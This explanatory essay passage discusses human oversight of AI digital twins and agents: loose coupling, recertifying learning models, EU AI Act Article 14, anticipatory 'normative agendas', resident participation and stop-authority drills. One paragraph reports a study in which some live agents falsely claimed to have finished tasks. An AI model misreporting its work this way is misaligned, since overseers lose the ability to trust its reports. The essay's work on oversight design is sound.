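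For example, a twin might adjust a patient's long-acting insulin once a week. If each new dose took effect two days after the twin chose it, a nurse would have two days to object. But the twin couldn't respond to a large meal the way a continuously connected pump can. A wrong dose could last a week, whereas a pump might correct its mistake within minutes. Loose coupling gives people more time to catch an error before it takes effect, but it can make an uncaught error last longer.

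Some processes are too fast for this arrangement. At the steel caster, where the metal moves at 50 millimetres a second, a 1 per cent mismatch between inflow and outflow changes the metal level by 30 millimetres a minute. The plant could leave control of the level to its PID controller and let the twin choose a set point once per shift, for a supervisor to check before the shift begins.

The closest real case so far is Utah's acne pilot after its hundredth patient, though it is not a digital twin. The AI has no continuous connection to the patient's body, but the doctor reviews its actions too late to provide the kind of delay that protects the insulin patient.

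A system can leave this path gradually. Users who want faster responses may shorten the interval from a week to a day and then to an hour, and no single change looks like a move to Active Steering. A plant can guard against this by fixing a minimum interval in advance and requiring a new safety review before anyone shortens it.

### Approving a model that keeps learning

Burr and colleagues assume that the control software for automated vehicles will need rigorous testing, formal verification and certification. A model that keeps learning while in use would need continuous recertification, which they expect to discourage such learning. If certification takes three months and the model updates itself every day, the certified version will be about 90 updates old when the certificate is issued.

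One way to keep control is to separate learning from use. Engineers collect data from the running system, train a new version elsewhere, test it and then install it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models that finish learning before they enter service. An aircraft maker that does this gives up rapid adaptation but always knows which version is flying.

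Another answer is to approve a range of changes in advance. American law lets a medical device manufacturer have a plan for later changes approved along with the device, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. This works for changes that the manufacturer can describe and test beforehand, but it suits a reconstructive model badly because nobody can list the categories that the model has yet to invent.

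At the steel plant, separate training would also let an engineer question the lower inflow estimate caused by the drifting sensor before installing that estimate.

### Human oversight in European law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has a broader rule for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and bring it "to a halt in a safe state".

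The taxonomy's controlled evolution path allows the outside agent to be an AI, but Article 14 would also require a high-risk system to have human overseers, because it specifies oversight by "natural persons."

The rule does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it after delays in technical standards and national assessment arrangements. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are covered only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs", although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company's twin could therefore keep learning for years outside the rules, unless regulators treat the accumulated learning as a design change.

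The AI Act's requirements apply less directly to industrial machinery and aircraft. The European Union requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for machinery that reflect the AI Act's, to apply by 2 August 2028. Future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements "into account", which is a weaker obligation.

Much also depends on what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's revised definition, AI used only to improve performance or quality does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A twin that adjusts the caster to prevent cracks might look like a quality tool, but its failure could injure someone if it could also make the mould overflow. An independent cut-off that prevented this would make the plant safer, and might also give its owner an argument that the twin was not a safety component.

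In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with Australian and other partners, published non-binding principles for using AI in industrial control systems. CISA and its partners advise operators to build in oversight and failsafes and to include AI in their incident response plans.

Article 14 covers three parts of human control fairly well but is weaker on the fourth, the ability to go back. It requires a way to reverse an output and stop the system, but it does not require an organisation to keep the staff and equipment to work without that system. It also applies to each high-risk system separately, so four charging twins could each have a working stop button and a competent overseer while nobody watched their combined load.

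### Limits before an agent starts

People can override a decision only if they can find it among everything else the system does. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that overseeing agents at separate decision points works poorly when they take many small actions. They imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice.

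If the head of the group approved every reply, there would be little point in having the secretary. A later review of the whole pattern might find the problem only after the students had lost their meetings. Baum and colleagues therefore propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person writes a document setting out the conditions for the agent's work before the work starts. They call this document a normative agenda and divide its content into four kinds. The traffic examples here are illustrations.

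| Content | For an agent that retimes traffic lights |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Shorten bus journeys first and car journeys second |
| Authorisation boundaries | Change any signal by at most five seconds at a time |
| Considerations | Some people need longer to cross the road |
| Escalation triggers | Ask an engineer when changes have added 15 seconds or more to the wait at any crossing |

Suppose each change makes pedestrians at one crossing wait two seconds longer. Every change is within the five-second boundary, and an engineer reviewing any one of them would have little reason to object. Twenty such changes would add 40 seconds to the wait, but the escalation trigger calls an engineer at the eighth, when the total reaches 16 seconds.

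Afterwards the engineer looks for patterns missing from the agenda and revises it. This requires software that can represent reasons with exceptions, keep records people can read, and apply revisions promptly.

Some of this is already common practice. Google's operators set limits for the cooling system before it acted, and Utah gave its prescribing AI a list of permitted treatments. The proposal mainly adds a plan for harm that builds up over many acceptable actions. Cheng and colleagues suggest implementing the triggers in software by using fixed rules to catch forbidden actions and a language model to assess ambiguous ones.

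The four kinds of content are unlikely to work equally well. Baum and colleagues cite a finding by Kilov and colleagues that language models handled tidy moral examples well but struggled to notice what mattered when the examples contained irrelevant detail. An agent may therefore miss a consideration such as a slow pedestrian, even if the agenda mentions it. A trigger based on measured seconds is more dependable, but it covers only harms that somebody thought to measure.

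The engineer also can't rely only on the agent's own records, so somebody has to measure the actual wait at the crossing. In a study of live agents by Shapira and colleagues, some agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda can become oversight theatre, with careful paperwork and no real control. Part of their response is that whoever deploys the agent owes an explanation to the people it harms, even if the harm was unforeseeable and nobody was at fault. They call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame, which depends on whether the explanation is good enough. If the software failed to follow a sound agenda, its provider owes an explanation too. An injured pedestrian would then have someone to question, but this does not settle who pays compensation.

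The argument is philosophical, and nobody has yet tested whether people who write such agendas catch more harm than people who review individual actions. It also covers only one person supervising one or more agents, not agents that negotiate with one another or deployments with several people in charge, so it suits Active Steering better than the Symbiotic stage. Baum and colleagues argue that the approach is compatible with Article 14. They also accept that organisations should postpone deploying a high-risk agent if it needs anticipatory oversight that current software cannot support.

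### Letting residents choose what counts

Unlike a research group, where one head can write the agenda, a city has residents who want different things. A traffic engineer might put bus journeys first, while a parent might care most about a safe crossing near a school. Dawkins and Kitchin argue that residents should help steer a city's digital twin, partly because the twin's measures can become standards for the city itself.

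Dawkins and Kitchin point out that engineers first developed digital twins for products such as cars, which are finished when they leave the factory, whereas a city keeps changing in response to its residents, economy and environment. They discuss Bettencourt's objection that nobody can search all the possible futures of such a system for the best one, and reply that a city twin may be more useful for helping people see and discuss what is happening than for optimising the whole city.

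One proposal is to treat the city's data as a commons, a resource that people share and manage through agreed processes and institutions. Open data and open-source software would let residents and researchers examine what the city's digital twin contains. Access from home could also bring in people who don't attend planning meetings.

Access to a model alone gives residents little control. Someone who can rotate a three-dimensional model of a street but can't ask the city to measure waiting times at its crossing can only see other people's decisions more clearly. To weaken performative lock-in, residents have to help choose what is measured and how much each measure counts. A city could let residents propose a measure each year, publish the results beside its traffic speeds and require officials to explain any decision that made the new measure worse.

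City twins face practical obstacles. Dawkins and Kitchin report that some have failed because data were missing, unrepresentative or out of date. Many projects are custom-built, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere. Commercial platforms often restrict access to their data, so outsiders may struggle to judge its quality. A city that depends on a single supplier could also lose its twin if that company stops trading, as the platform provider Cityzenith did in 2023.

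Participation could also favour residents with the most free time, and measuring more of what residents care about could mean monitoring them more closely. Dawkins and Kitchin make a good case in principle, but they report no trial in which residents changed what a twin measured and the city then made different decisions. They also note that existing 3D city models support much of the consultation they want, so a city can try this kind of participation before it pays for a live twin.

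### Checks before a transition

An operator can test most of these protections before giving a system more authority. The table lists five suggested checks, based on the problems at earlier stages.

| Check | What counts as passing |
|---|---|
| Timed return to manual operation | An ordinary shift takes over without warning before a fault could cause serious harm |
| Independent measure of success | People outside the project collect it, and the system cannot change it |
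| Named person with authority to stop the system | That person or a deputy is always available and has stopped it in a drill |
| Joint test with neighbouring systems | Their combined effect stays within safe limits, even when all respond to the same signal |
| Expiry date | The system loses its new authority unless somebody renews it |

The timed return should take place on an ordinary night shift, because a team of the plant's best operators would show only the plant's best performance. Frequent drills provide evidence as well as practice, but a short run of successes is weak evidence, as with Utah's first 100 prescriptions. A plant with a 45 per cent chance of failing each drill would still pass five independent drills in a row about one time in 20. It would have the same chance of passing 20 in a row if its failure rate were about 14 per cent.

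For the caster, the independent measure could be the number of cracks that inspectors find in a random sample of billets. The plant should choose this measure and a passing score before the trial begins. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the system may settle on whichever measure makes it look successful.

The person with authority to stop the system also needs the practical power to do it. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty over AI infrastructure, which rests on ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe the infrastructure and act on it. A city may own its traffic twin but need the supplier's engineers to switch it off, which a drill can reveal. A plant manager may have the right to stop the line but lose a bonus for missing the production target, and fixing that requires a change to the manager's contract. Where a committee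 holds the authority, RAND's counts of decisive coalitions can show whether the human members could still stop the system without an AI's vote.

The joint test is harder, because a city may not control all the systems involved. It can at least ask their owners to run them together in simulation under the same conditions, such as a sudden drop in the electricity price. If the owners refuse, the city can set a hard limit on each system, as with the four charging districts. A learning system would need a new test after any substantial update.

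An expiry date, like the 12-month limit in Nolla's agreement with Utah, ends the system's authority unless people renew it. The older controls must be ready to take over on that date, so the plant should repeat the other four checks before each renewal. If the plant fails a check, it can keep the twin as an adviser while it trains more operators or repairs the manual controls.
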